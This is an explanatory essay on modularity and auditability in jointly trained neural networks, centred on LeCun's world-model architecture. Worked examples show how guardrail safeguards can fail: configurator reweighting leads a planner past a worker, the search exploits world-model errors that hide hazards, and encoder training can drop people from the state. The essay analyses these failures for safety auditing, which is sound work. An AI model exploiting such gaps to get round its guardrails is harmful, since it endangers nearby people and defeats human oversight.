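# Architectural and functional modularity in jointly trained neural systems

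## What a module is in a network trained as a whole

A system is modular if it can be divided into relatively independent parts, called modules, each of which handles one part of the work. Engineers value modularity because it makes faults easier to find and repair and lets them change one module without disrupting the rest. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the interest in modular networks partly to biology, since brains show modular structure at several scales.

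An artificial neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes using examples. Designers usually draw a big network as boxes joined by arrows and give each box a job. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture with separate boxes for predicting the world, scoring outcomes and choosing actions. Designers often then train all the boxes together. The drawing doesn't show whether each box ends up doing its assigned job, because that depends on the trained weights.

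### A converter and a pricer

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose a shop sells ribbon in packs of 2 metres, at 3 euros a metre, and a network has to turn an order of x packs into a price y. Its designer divides it into a "unit converter", which multiplies x by a weight w₁ to get metres, and a "pricer", which multiplies the result by a weight w₂ to get euros. The number passed between them is their interface. The designer intends w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, but the training examples contain only orders and final prices, so they show only that y = 6x.

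Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For an order of one pack a common choice is

L = ½(6 − w₁w₂)²

This is zero at every pair whose product is 6, such as 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 0.01 and 600. More examples of the same sort do not help, because each imposes the same condition on the product.

Gradient descent is the procedure that changes every weight a little, again and again, in the direction that lowers the loss. To find that direction it needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Backpropagation computes those derivatives by starting from the error at the output and carrying it backwards through the later weights to the earlier ones. With a small step size η, the changes here are

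change in w₁ = η · (6 − w₁w₂) · w₂

change in w₂ = η · (6 − w₁w₂) · w₁

During training, the change to the converter's weight depends on the pricer's weight, and vice versa. This is the only way they influence each other, but the influence is substantial.

If both weights start at 1 and η = 0.01, the error is 5 and the first step moves both weights to 1.05. Because they are still equal, the next step also moves them by equal amounts, and they stay equal throughout the run. Such a pair can stop changing only where w² = 6, which puts both weights at about 2.45. Hofmann (2026) studies this two-weight system in *The Map Behind the Flow* with a target of 1 instead of 6, and weights that start equal also stay exactly equal in that case.

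The trained network prices every order correctly, but its converter turns one pack into 2.45 "metres". Replacing the converter with a correct one lowers the price of a pack to 4.90 euros, because training had set the pricer's weight to compensate for the converter's. This adjustment of jointly trained modules to one another's errors and conventions is called co-adaptation. This example uses end-to-end training, in which a loss on the final output changes every trainable module.

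The starting weights mostly determined how the work was divided. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed the same kind of loss and noted that multiplying one weight by any nonzero number and dividing the other by it leaves the error unchanged. They showed that, as a consequence, training with very small steps keeps the difference w₁² − w₂² constant. A run that starts at 1 and 2.45, where the difference is about −5, therefore ends at 2 and 3, which matches the diagram by luck. If the starting values are swapped, the run ends at 3 and 2, and the box labelled "converter" multiplies by the price per metre.

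Steps of a realistic size weaken the influence of the starting weights. Each step multiplies the difference by 1 − η² · error², according to Hofmann's algebra, which also holds for a target of 6. Large errors and large steps therefore push the two weights towards an even split. In the run that starts at 1 and 2.45, with η = 0.01, the effect is under one per cent. Saxe and colleagues also treat equal weights as a reasonable approximation when training starts from small random values, as it commonly does. In either case, the process has nothing to do with metres or euros.

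Whole layers have more of this freedom than single weights. A layer is a table of weights, or matrix, and two linear layers in a row compute the product W₂W₁. Multiplying W₁ on the left by any invertible matrix and W₂ on the right by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. If the first layer passes 100 numbers to the second, that invertible matrix has 10,000 entries that the loss on the output does not determine. The initial weights still constrain how the two layers divide the product between them, because *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives a corresponding conserved quantity, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ.

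These networks are linear, unlike real ones. Saxe and colleagues note that a linear network of any depth is equivalent to a single layer and will do badly on complex problems. They found that a small nonlinear network learned one task along much the same curves, but warned that the resemblance probably depends on the task. The basic point does not depend on linearity, however. If the first module scrambles its result in any reversible way, and the second undoes the scrambling before doing anything else, the output is unchanged. A toy example cannot show how far a real network drifts in that direction, which depends on how flexible its modules are and how training happens to run.

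There is a simple remedy in the toy case. Give the converter a loss of its own:

L = ½(6 − w₁w₂)² + ½(2 − w₁)²

Only the pair 2 and 3 now brings the total to zero. Starting again from 1 and 1, the weights first climb to about 2.45 each, much as before, and then move slowly along the curve w₁w₂ = 6 until the converter reaches 2. This remedy requires somebody to supply the correct length for each order. That is easy for ribbon, but when a module's output is a list of several hundred learned numbers, it is often unclear what the correct value would be.

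### Three meanings of the word

The ribbon network has two modules in one sense of the word and arguably none in another, so the senses need separate names.

An *architectural module* is a part of a network that the designers draw and name separately. It has its own inputs and outputs, and usually its own weights. The converter is an architectural module regardless of the value its weight ends up with.

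*Structural modularity* is the degree to which connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. Amer and Maul describe a standard measure, Newman's Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance if every unit kept its number of connections. Suppose there are two groups of four units, with every unit joined to the others in its group and a single connection between the groups. Twelve of the thirteen connections, or about 0.92, fall inside groups. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so Q is about 0.42. For two groups of equal size, the maximum Q is 0.5.

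A *functional module* is a part of a trained network that performs one computation and can be disabled or changed by an experimenter without much effect on the other parts. This is the sense that matters to anyone who wants to examine the parts one at a time, and it is the hardest to measure. Béna and Goodman (2021) point to one reason in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*: a sub-network that has always received input from elsewhere can seldom do its supposed task alone without retraining, and retraining changes the sub-network being studied.

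None of these properties guarantees another. The converter at 2.45 is an architectural module but not a functional one. Densely connected groups with few connections between them may still share their work, as Béna and Goodman found in experiments on small networks. Separate functions can also develop within one architectural module. Suppose a single layer, drawn as one box, takes a length of ribbon and a length of string as inputs and outputs a price for each. After training on enough varied orders, it has one weight from ribbon to ribbon price, one from string to string price, and zeros elsewhere, so it performs two separable computations.

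### Near-decomposability

The idea of separability has a longer history outside machine learning. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which interactions among the parts are weak but not negligible.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles to one temperature within a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at the same temperature. Simon generalized from cases like this that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the building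 as a whole.

He also used a safe to illustrate how much separability helps a search. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to ten times fifty, or 500. Checking a complicated system part by part similarly depends on being able to tell whether each part is correct without first getting the others right.

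Simon's test for near-decomposability is to write down how strongly each element affects every other and check whether the large numbers fall within the parts. For the ribbon network, a version of this test measures how much a small change to each weight alters the push that gradient descent exerts on that weight and on the other. When both weights are 2.45, all four numbers are 6. The link between the two modules is then as strong as each module's link to itself, which is about as far from near-decomposable as such a system can get. With the converter's own loss added and the weights at 2 and 3, the converter's effect on itself is 10, the pricer's is 4, and the effect of each on the other is still 6. The extra loss therefore fixes which module does which job, but a disturbance to one module will still cause further training to move the other.

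Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature because complex things form much faster when they can be assembled from pieces that are already stable on their own. That reason does not obviously apply to end-to-end training, where no stage requires a module to work by itself.

### Double dissociation

The other old idea comes from the study of brain damage. If an injury to one area harms ability 1 and spares ability 2, the two may be separate, or ability 1 may be more demanding and so fail first under any damage. Finding the opposite pattern as well rules out the second explanation. In a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, disabling part A harms only function A, and disabling part B harms only function B. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the standard example of language, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech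 production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. The equivalent procedure in an artificial network is ablation, which means disabling part of the network to see which abilities suffer.

In the ribbon network, whether a double dissociation appears depends on what the experimenter measures. In the version with weights 2 and 3, the work is divided exactly as labelled, but setting either weight to zero makes every price zero. Measuring prices alone therefore reveals no dissociation, because the modules sit in a chain and the output needs both. Measuring each function separately does reveal one. With the pricer disabled, the interface still carries the right number of metres, and with the converter disabled, the pricer still gives the right price if it is fed the true length. In the version with weights 2.45 and 2.45, those same measurements are wrong even before any damage.

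Psychologists have argued for decades over how much a double dissociation proves. In *Commentary on Thomas*, McClelland and Lupyan warn against accepting without scrutiny the standard inference from a double dissociation to separate specialised modules. They rely partly on David Plaut's 1995 work, *Double dissociation without modularity*. Plaut damaged an artificial network that pronounced written words. Damage to one pathway mostly impaired abstract words and damage to another mostly impaired concrete ones, although the network had no module for either class. Random damage to a single pathway could also produce either pattern, depending on which connections it hit.

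That last detail most weakens the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules, because neurologists often work from one patient of each kind, and two lesions in the same pathway could have produced both. However, Plaut's network had separate layers for spelling, meaning and sound, and it is still disputed whether a fully distributed network can produce a genuine double dissociation. *Systemic neuropsychology*, a 2026 paper, sides with the critics and treats a double dissociation as something that reorganisation across a distributed system might also produce. An experimenter with an artificial network is at least better placed than a neurologist, because they can repeat the same damage with a thousand random variations and average the results. A double dissociation that survives this is decent evidence of separate function, but not proof.

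### What separability depends on

A claim that two parts are separable is incomplete unless it specifies how much interference is tolerable, for which functions, over which inputs, and at which level of description.

How much interaction to allow between modules is a choice. In Simon's example, the walls between a building's rooms leak a little heat, and he said explicitly that the number of systems that count as nearly decomposable depends on how good an approximation one insists on. Interaction that is harmless in a price estimate could be unacceptable in a safety check.

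Whether a system appears modular also depends on which function is studied. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* reports on JB, a patient with a selective deficit of short-term memory, and concludes that the brain's system for briefly holding speech sounds is separate anatomically as well as in psychological theory. The paper acknowledges that operations on meaning may be organised differently, so one good dissociation does not show that the whole system is modular.

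Inputs are easier to overlook. The ribbon network, at 2 and 3, could have an extra connection that carries the raw order straight to the pricer only when the order exceeds 100 packs. On orders of 100 packs or fewer, the two modules would be completely separate, and no test on those orders would reveal the connection. On an order of 500, the price would no longer depend on the converter alone. The modules would be separate only over a range of inputs, and a tester who did not know about the extra connection would have no particular reason to try 500.

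He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that neural network researchers adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description, which are what a system computes, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, performs addition. It may do so in decimal digits with carrying or in binary, and it may be made of gears or silicon. "Convert to metres, then price" is a fair account of what the ribbon network computes overall, whatever its weights, but it describes the network's steps correctly only when the weights are 2 and 3, not when they are 2.45 and 2.45. The two networks give the same price for every order, so testing their prices cannot distinguish them.

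## What an audit needs from a world model, a cost and a planner

The ribbon shop's customers don't need the converter to produce metres, but an auditor might. To approve the network by checking a shop rule about lengths, the auditor needs the number passed between the modules to be a length. The same need arises, with more at stake, in LeCun's architecture, about which he and others have made safety claims.

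### LeCun's modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out the design in a position paper on OpenReview, a website where researchers post and review papers. It was a proposal, and he thought that making it work on non-trivial tasks would probably take many years. It has six modules:

- The perception module is an encoder. It turns camera images and other observations into a latent state, a vector of learned numbers that describes the situation to the other modules.
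- The world model predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. It also estimates what the sensors have missed.
- The cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. Lower is better.
- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states together with their costs.
- The actor proposes actions and searches for better ones, so it contains the planner. It can also contain a policy, a network that outputs actions directly, without an explicit search.
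- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. For a robot looking for a screw in a cluttered drawer, it would tune perception to screws and set finding one as the goal.

Meta AI, where LeCun then worked, described these as six separate modules, and architecturally they are. LeCun assumes that all of them are differentiable, meaning that a computer can work out how a small change to a module's input would change its output. Derivatives of the cost can therefore travel backwards through the world model to the actions and to perception.

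The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a set of fixed formulas that the designers write. For a robot, they might penalise overheating, a low battery or pain in nearby humans. A guardrail cost, which scores safety violations, is also part of IC. LeCun insists that neither training nor outside interference may alter IC, because the agent could otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. TC is the critic, a trained module that predicts future intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, the system retrieves from memory a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time after it, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error of its prediction. The configurator sets the weights u and v so that the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times.

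### The planning loop

Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a shelf 5 metres down an aisle and, for simplicity, its latent state is a single number, its position. Perception encodes the current camera image as 0, and the actor proposes a move of 1 metre. The world model predicts a new position of 0 + 1 = 1. The cost module scores this position by its squared distance from the shelf, (1 − 5)² = 16.

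The actor then revises the proposal. The derivative of the cost with respect to the move is 2 × (1 − 5) = −8, so a longer move would have a lower cost. With a step size of 0.25, the first revision lengthens the move from 1 metre to 3, which lowers the cost to 4, and the second lengthens it to 4 metres, which lowers the cost to 1. The robot acts when further revisions barely reduce the cost.

In the full version, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each action in turn, and the planner adds up the costs of the predicted states. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world and plans again. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the world model and part of the cost are learned.

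Planning of this sort, which LeCun calls Mode-2, changes the proposed actions but not the network's weights. In Mode-1, the policy maps the latent state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. He includes Mode-1 because planning is slow, and he proposes training the policy to imitate the planner's results.

### Who claims what

LeCun has presented this design as safe for several years. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) defined a guardrail objective as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), presented at Harvard the next year, described the goal as systems that are "steerable and safe". In April 2026, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) similarly promised "controllable and safe" systems that find their actions by search, "subject to safety guardrails". AMI Labs, the company he helped to found, makes the same promise on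 its website. The reasoning is that if an agent acts only to lower a cost, and people write the safety terms in that cost, people can control what the agent avoids.

That is a claim about control, and LeCun does not say that anyone could audit such a system module by module. The claim about auditing comes from Nabla, a healthcare software company with an exclusive partnership with AMI. Nabla (2025) announced that world models would enable "deterministic, auditable decision-making". LeCun's quote in the announcement only praises the company. Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026), in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*, repeated the claim and added the word "safe". Lebrun has a stake in both companies, since Nabla's announcement named him as AMI's next chief executive. Neither text explains how an audit would work or mentions modules. Determinism wouldn't be enough to make a system auditable,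 since the ribbon network with the faulty converter is also deterministic.

Two other works come closer to auditing by module, but neither proposes that an auditor could approve a system by passing its modules one at a time. Soon after LeCun's paper appeared, Vendrov argued in *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* that the design would make interpretability "much easier", because the agent plans explicitly with a model whose only job is to predict. If people could read the model's latent states, they could check each plan for catastrophic outcomes before the agent acted on it. But Vendrov also expected most safety-relevant properties to emerge from interactions between the parts. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that tests of the whole agent reveal little about specific failures, and calls for supplementing them with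 separate metrics for a world model's components, including its predictions and its rewards.

### The audit argument and its conditions

That stronger claim has to be put together from these pieces. A fair reconstruction runs as follows:

1. The planner chooses the action sequence with the lowest total cost among those it considers.
2. The cost of an unsafe state is higher than any benefit the agent could gain by entering it.
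3. The world model predicts correctly whether a sequence leads to an unsafe state.
4. An auditor can establish each of these facts by examining the planner, the cost and the world model separately.
5. Therefore an auditor who has passed all three modules knows that the agent will not choose an unsafe sequence while it is considering a safe one.

If the first three premises are true, they support a conclusion about the agent's behaviour. The fourth, which is about modularity, is harder to satisfy than the diagram makes it look. It depends on five conditions.

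An audit needs each module to do the job it is named for. Suppose training has led the world model to predict a collision whenever the planner evaluates a left turn at the loading bay, where left turns used to waste time. The planner will avoid left turns and the robot's behaviour will look sensible, but the world model's prediction has in effect determined the route. An auditor who looks for the reason in the cost won't find it there. Vendrov raised this possibility, writing that the world model or the configurator might learn "implicit policies", especially under end-to-end training.

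Modules that don't do their jobs are not rare even in ordinary software. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audits 25 modules with names from cognitive science in an agent built around a large language model. The values that 18 of them computed never reached the agent's output. The other seven did a little more, but none influenced the agent's control flow. Most of these faults were visible in the code. Trained networks are harder to check, because the code may show that one module passes its result to the next but not what the next module's weights do with it.

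The latent state also has to mean what the auditor takes it to mean. Suppose the ribbon shop forbids orders longer than 100 metres and enforces the limit with a fixed rule that rejects any number above 100 at the interface. With weights of 1 and 6, which give correct prices, an order of 80 packs appears at the interface as 80, although it is 160 metres long. The rule therefore lets the order through, even though it is simple and nobody has tampered with it.

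A third requirement is that the system has no bypass, meaning a route by which it can produce its behaviour without using the module under inspection. LeCun's Mode-1 is a bypass by design, because a policy can choose actions without consulting the guardrail costs or the world model, even after an auditor has approved both. A policy that imitates a safe planner may be safe, but the auditor would have to examine the policy to establish that. Other bypasses are harder to notice. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) audited a modular agent that allocated investments in a simulated market, and found that bypassing its runtime verifier made no visible difference to outcomes, so good results were no evidence that the verifier was doing anything.

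The auditor has to inspect the same cost that selects actions. In LeCun's design, the hand-written terms are only part of that cost. The critic adds its predictions, and the configurator weights everything. His hierarchical version also generates new costs while it runs. In an example from his 2026 slides, an agent in a New York office plans a trip to Paris. The top level of the planner minimises the distance to Paris, and gives the level below it the subgoal of minimising the distance to the airport. The agent therefore moves its legs to meet a subgoal that no designer wrote. The slides show guardrail costs at each level, which helps, but an auditor would need to check each one separately.

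Finally, all of this has to remain true after further training, because an audit describes only the weights at the time of the audit. LeCun intends the agent to keep learning. In the 2022 design, it can correct its world model after an action by comparing the prediction with what happened, and it retrains its critic from memory. In 2026 he still recommended adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. If an update changes how the encoder represents people, a guardrail can stop working even though the guardrail itself hasn't changed. The auditor then needs either to repeat the tests after each update or to have some reason to think that updates don't affect the relevant parts.

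Even when all five conditions hold, good results for the parts may not mean a good result for the whole. In Alzahrani's agent, the module that generated market scenarios lost most of the information about the market's hidden state, but improving the module's local accuracy did not improve the agent's decisions. Vendrov compared LeCun's agent to a self-driving car, whose components are fairly easy to understand and debug in isolation but need enormous amounts of testing for their interactions with each other and with varied surroundings. Because of this gap, *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* also calls for research into how well a model's internal metrics track the performance of the whole agent.

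### A fixed penalty with an adjustable weight

Some of these conditions can fail on paper, before anyone trains anything. The clearest case is the weight on a guardrail.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take either a shortcut that passes within arm's reach of a worker or a detour. A guardrail term gives a penalty of 10 for passing that close to a person and 0 otherwise. The other terms, for time and energy, total 2 for the shortcut and 6 for the detour. The configurator can leave the guardrail's weight at 1 or lower it to 0.1.

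| | Guardrail weight 1 | Guardrail weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 × 10 + 2 = 12 | 0.1 × 10 + 2 = 3 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 |
| Planner's choice | Detour | Shortcut |

The penalty is 10 in both columns, so it meets LeCun's requirement of immutability. The planner switches to the shortcut once the guardrail's weight falls below 0.4, because the weighted penalty is then less than the 4 points the shortcut saves. Locking the guardrail's weight at 1 doesn't solve the problem, because only the ratio between the weights matters. If the configurator multiplies every other weight by ten, the shortcut costs 10 + 20 = 30 and the detour costs 60, so the planner again takes the shortcut. A penalty of 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.004, but the weight could still fall below that unless it had a lower limit.

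LeCun saw part of this difficulty and warned that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost might make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He suggested that the configurator should perhaps only reweight the intrinsic terms, and reserve more flexible adjustments for the critic. But a simple reweighting is enough to make the robot take the shortcut. He also called the configurator the "most mysterious" of the design's least understood aspects, and left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. An auditor therefore has no mechanism to inspect yet to find out when the guardrail's weight might fall to 0.1.

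The critic could prolong the effect of a temporary weight change. In LeCun's equations, the intrinsic cost includes the configurator's weights. If the memory stores that total, a near miss that occurs while the guardrail's weight is 0.1 is recorded with a guardrail cost of 1 instead of 10. A critic trained on many such records will learn to predict a low cost for approaching people, and will keep doing so after the configurator has restored the weight to 1. Storing the unweighted terms would avoid the problem, though LeCun doesn't discuss this choice.

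Designers could also take the guardrail out of the sum. The planner would first discard every sequence that the guardrail flags, then choose the remaining one with the lowest cost. With this hard rule, the weights would have no effect on the guardrail. LeCun's phrase "subject to safety guardrails" fits it quite well, although his diagrams show guardrails as costs next to the task cost.

### A fixed formula that reads a learned state

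A hard rule would still depend on the latent state. LeCun specifies that the intrinsic cost takes as input either the current state from perception or a future state from the world model. For some present dangers, a robot can avoid this dependence by reading its own temperature or the force on its arm directly from a sensor. But no sensor can measure the future, so when the planner considers a route the robot has not yet taken, the guardrail has only the predicted latent state as input. Training determines what that state means, even though the guardrail's formula is immutable.

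The planner's search for the lowest-cost route makes small errors in the predicted state more serious than they look. Suppose it compares 1,000 candidate routes, of which 900 are safe and have a cost of 6 each. The other 100 pass too close to a worker and have a cost of 2 each before a penalty of 10. The predicted state shows the worker correctly on 99 of these, so their cost rises to 12. On the last route, the worker is missing from the prediction, so no penalty applies and the planner chooses that route because its cost is still 2.

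An auditor who tested the world model on routes drawn at random from this set would find one error in a thousand and might reasonably be satisfied. But the planner searches for the lowest cost, and a missed hazard lowers the cost. A hard rule wouldn't help here, because the guardrail doesn't flag the misread route. The numbers are invented, and a real planner may examine too few routes to find the bad one, or its designers may penalise plans about which the model is uncertain. Still, the example shows why the world model's average accuracy cannot by itself support the premise that it recognises unsafe sequences. The auditor needs to know its accuracy on the plans the search prefers, and so has to test the world model, the cost and the planner together.

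### What the explicit design offers an auditor

The case for LeCun's design is stronger when it is compared with a single policy network. A policy that took the shortcut past the worker would leave a record of its observations, its activations and its action. The planning robot could also record the routes it considered, the state it predicted for each, every cost term and every weight. The flaw in the example is real, but an investigator could find it unusually easily. The record would show a guardrail penalty of 10, a weight of 0.1 and a total of 3, and the investigator could trace the decision to the configurator within minutes.

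*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists what a post-deployment audit needs to reach a defensible verdict: the action, its context, whether it broke a stated policy, which component was responsible, and a guarantee that the record is intact. An explicit planner makes it easier to name the responsible component, but a log cannot identify it reliably if the modules do not perform the functions their labels describe, as with the world model that had come to choose the route.

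Readers of Vendrov's essay disagreed about how much the explicit structure helps. One objected that the world model would still be "a big old pile of vectors", no easier to read than any other network. Another reader conceded that the states might be hard to decode, but replied that a planner at least provides a causal explanation of each action: the agent took it because it predicted a particular low-cost state. Working out a policy network's aims from its activations would be much harder. The reply seems right as a comparison between the two designs. The commenter added that the argument requires the model and the actor to stay separate throughout training, which they thought LeCun had assumed without defending.

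The other point of dispute was whether the modules would stay separate. One commenter was moderately optimistic that a world model could remain just a world model, because designers can tailor its structure and learning algorithm narrowly to prediction. Another thought that training the modules separately would let people reason about each one from its own training procedure. Vendrov first wrote that the whole architecture would be trained end to end, but corrected this when a reader pointed out that LeCun never says so. He still expected some co-adaptation, because the configurator has to learn how to adjust the world model, the cost and the actor. He doubted that it could learn this well if each were a self-contained module that engineers could swap for another.

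## Tracing which losses train which modules

Whether two modules co-adapt depends first on which losses change their weights. An auditor can usually work this out from a paper's equations, before testing anything, by drawing a table with a row for each loss and a column for each module. The auditor fills in each row by following the calculation backwards from the loss and marking every module with trainable weights along the way, because the loss changes those weights.

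With the extra loss for its converter, the ribbon shop's network gives a very small table:

| Loss | Converter | Pricer |
|---|---|---|
| Price error, ½(6 − w₁w₂)² | ✓ | ✓ |
| Length error, ½(2 − w₁)² | ✓ | – |

The price row has two marks because the price loss trains two modules, which makes this joint training. Two losses train the converter, as the marks in its column show, so its weight has to suit both.

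Designers have two ways to stop a loss from training a module. Freezing the module fixes its weights, but gradients can still pass through it and change the modules before it. A stop-gradient blocks gradients at a chosen point, so the loss cannot train anything before that point through that path. The loss may still train a module through another path, since a module often feeds into the same loss in two places.

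### Gradients that choose actions

Gradients that don't update any weights don't belong in the table. The warehouse robot, for example, used gradients to lengthen its move without changing its weights.

Several recent systems plan in a similar way, using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's name for a world model that predicts latent states instead of pixels. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) runs AdamW, an optimiser normally used to train weights, on candidate actions for up to 90 rounds. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) plans without gradients. It uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again near those. In *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a driving model scores a fixed list of 256 or 8,192 trajectories and picks the one with the best score.

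All three systems use essentially the same cost, the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of a picture of the goal:

C = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

This cost gets no row because it is used to select actions and trains nothing, and it gets no column because its formula has no weights of its own. But the encoder helps produce both vectors in the formula, so any loss that trains the encoder also changes what the cost measures.

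None of these planners has a guardrail cost. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their planner doesn't explicitly optimise for safety, and this lowers its benchmark score. With 256 candidate trajectories, their model scores 84.1 without the benchmark's multiplicative safety terms and 67.3 with them.

### When a cost trains the encoder

Designers could also use the cost for learning. Let θ be the encoder's weights, z the latent state, a an action, ẑ the predicted next state and C a cost that depends on ẑ. The chain rule gives one derivative for the action and another for the encoder's weights:

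∂C/∂a = ∂C/∂ẑ · ∂ẑ/∂a

∂C/∂θ = ∂C/∂ẑ · ∂ẑ/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

Both start with the same factor, but following the first changes what the robot does, while following the second changes how the encoder describes the situation, which can lower the cost even if the robot doesn't move.

Suppose the warehouse robot is 2 metres down the aisle and the shelf is still at 5 metres. The robot's encoder multiplies the true position by a weight w, which starts at 1, so the latent state is 2. For a move of 0, the cost is (2 − 5)² = 9. The derivative with respect to the move is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6, so a planner would move the robot forward. The derivative with respect to w is −6 × 2 = −12, so a training step of size 0.125 raises w from 1 to 2.5. The latent state becomes 2.5 × 2 = 5 and the cost drops to 0, though the robot is still 3 metres short of the shelf.

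The same mechanism would be dangerous with a guardrail cost. If the cost penalises states that show a worker nearby, training could lower it by making the encoder leave workers out of the state.

LeCun's 2022 paper permits this path, since it lets derivatives of the cost reach perception and doesn't restrict their use to planning. The JEPA systems in this section don't use the path, because their planners minimise the goal cost only after training, when the weights are fixed.

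Maes and colleagues face a related problem, because a prediction loss can also reward an encoder for making its output easy to predict. The encoder produces both the world model's input and the target that the prediction has to match. If it maps every observation to the same vector, the next state is trivial to predict and the loss is zero. They call this collapse, and report that their prediction loss leads to it when used alone. To prevent it, they add a second loss, SIGReg, which pushes the latent states in a batch towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. SIGReg penalizes a constant vector because it has no spread.

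SIGReg doesn't stop the encoder from dropping what changes within an episode. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an idealised case and show it on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. An encoder that records only the background, and not the robot arm, makes prediction easy because the background stays the same throughout an episode. It can also satisfy SIGReg, because backgrounds differ between episodes.

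With SIGReg but no further loss, the models did about as well on planning tasks as an arm that never moves. In one series of experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true actions with actions from another episode, and the predicted states changed by less than 5 per cent in all fifteen training runs. To fix this, they added an inverse-dynamics loss, for which a small extra network predicts the action taken between two successive latent states. At the lowest level of their model, the target for this loss is the recorded action, which the encoder cannot alter.

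This was a prediction loss, so it isn't direct evidence about training an encoder on a guardrail. It does show that an encoder will leave out the agent itself if the losses allow it. For each mark in the encoder's column, an auditor should therefore check whether the encoder can also change the target. It can if the target is a latent state that it produces during training, but not if the target is a recorded action or camera image.

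### From frozen encoders to shared ones

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, two world models for robots that build on previously trained encoders, have the simplest tables. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) describes both as keeping the encoder frozen and learning only to predict its latent states. The prediction loss therefore has a single mark, because it trains the predictor and leaves the encoder unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also use a frozen encoder in one of their driving baselines, and note that this baseline needs no protection against collapse because its targets are fixed.

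Their own model, AD-E2E-JEPA, keeps the frozen encoder but adds a trainable projector, a small network that compresses the encoder's output before the world model receives it. This makes planning about 100 times faster. The projector could now collapse, so Zhu and colleagues apply SIGReg and put a stop-gradient on the target. The prediction loss still trains the projector, because gradients reach it through the world model's input, which the projector also produces.

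LeWorldModel has no frozen part. Its prediction loss trains the encoder and the world model together, and SIGReg also trains the encoder. Maes and colleagues state that they use no stop-gradient, and they call this end-to-end training, as most papers on JEPAs would. The term covers only the path from pixels to predicted latent states, since no loss acts on the robot's behaviour and the planner has no weights to train.

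H-JEPA stacks several such models. Level 1 predicts a short time ahead, and each higher level encodes the latent states from the level below and predicts further ahead in its own latent space. During planning, the top level predicts states leading towards the goal, and these become subgoals for the level below. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, using three levels raised the success rate from 18 to 73 per cent.

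The losses of the upper levels train the encoders below them, so the level-1 encoder has to support predictions at every level. Only the level-1 loss trains the level-1 predictor, because level 2 takes encoded states as input rather than predicted ones. Sharing the encoder did not visibly harm level 1, which had lower prediction errors on DROID in a two-level H-JEPA than when Zhang and colleagues trained it alone.

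The information that the upper levels keep matters more to an auditor. In one simulated environment, an agent shares four rooms with a second dot that moves independently and teleports at random times. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover both positions from each level's latent states. The agent's position was easy to recover at every level, but the other dot's became harder to recover at higher levels. This is sensible for planning a route, since nobody can predict the dot's position far ahead and it doesn't affect the task. But a guardrail meant to keep the agent away from the dot would have little information about the dot's position at the upper levels.

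The planning objective also depends on the latent space in which it is computed, even when its formula is fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept the level-1 world model and the planner fixed and changed only the level at which they measured distance to the goal. In the maze, every multi-level model did better with at least one of the higher-level distances than with the level-1 distance. On two manipulation tasks, where the upper levels had discarded little, using higher-level distances gave no clear benefit.

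Zhang and colleagues' models for the simulated environments have no stop-gradients. The DROID version has one at level 2, where the target of the inverse-dynamics loss is a learned summary of several actions. Without the stop-gradient, the loss could train the network that produces the summary to make it easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues also tested a stop-gradient on the prediction target at level 1. With SIGReg and the inverse-dynamics loss in place, its effect was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the planner's random search, although they trained only one model per setting.

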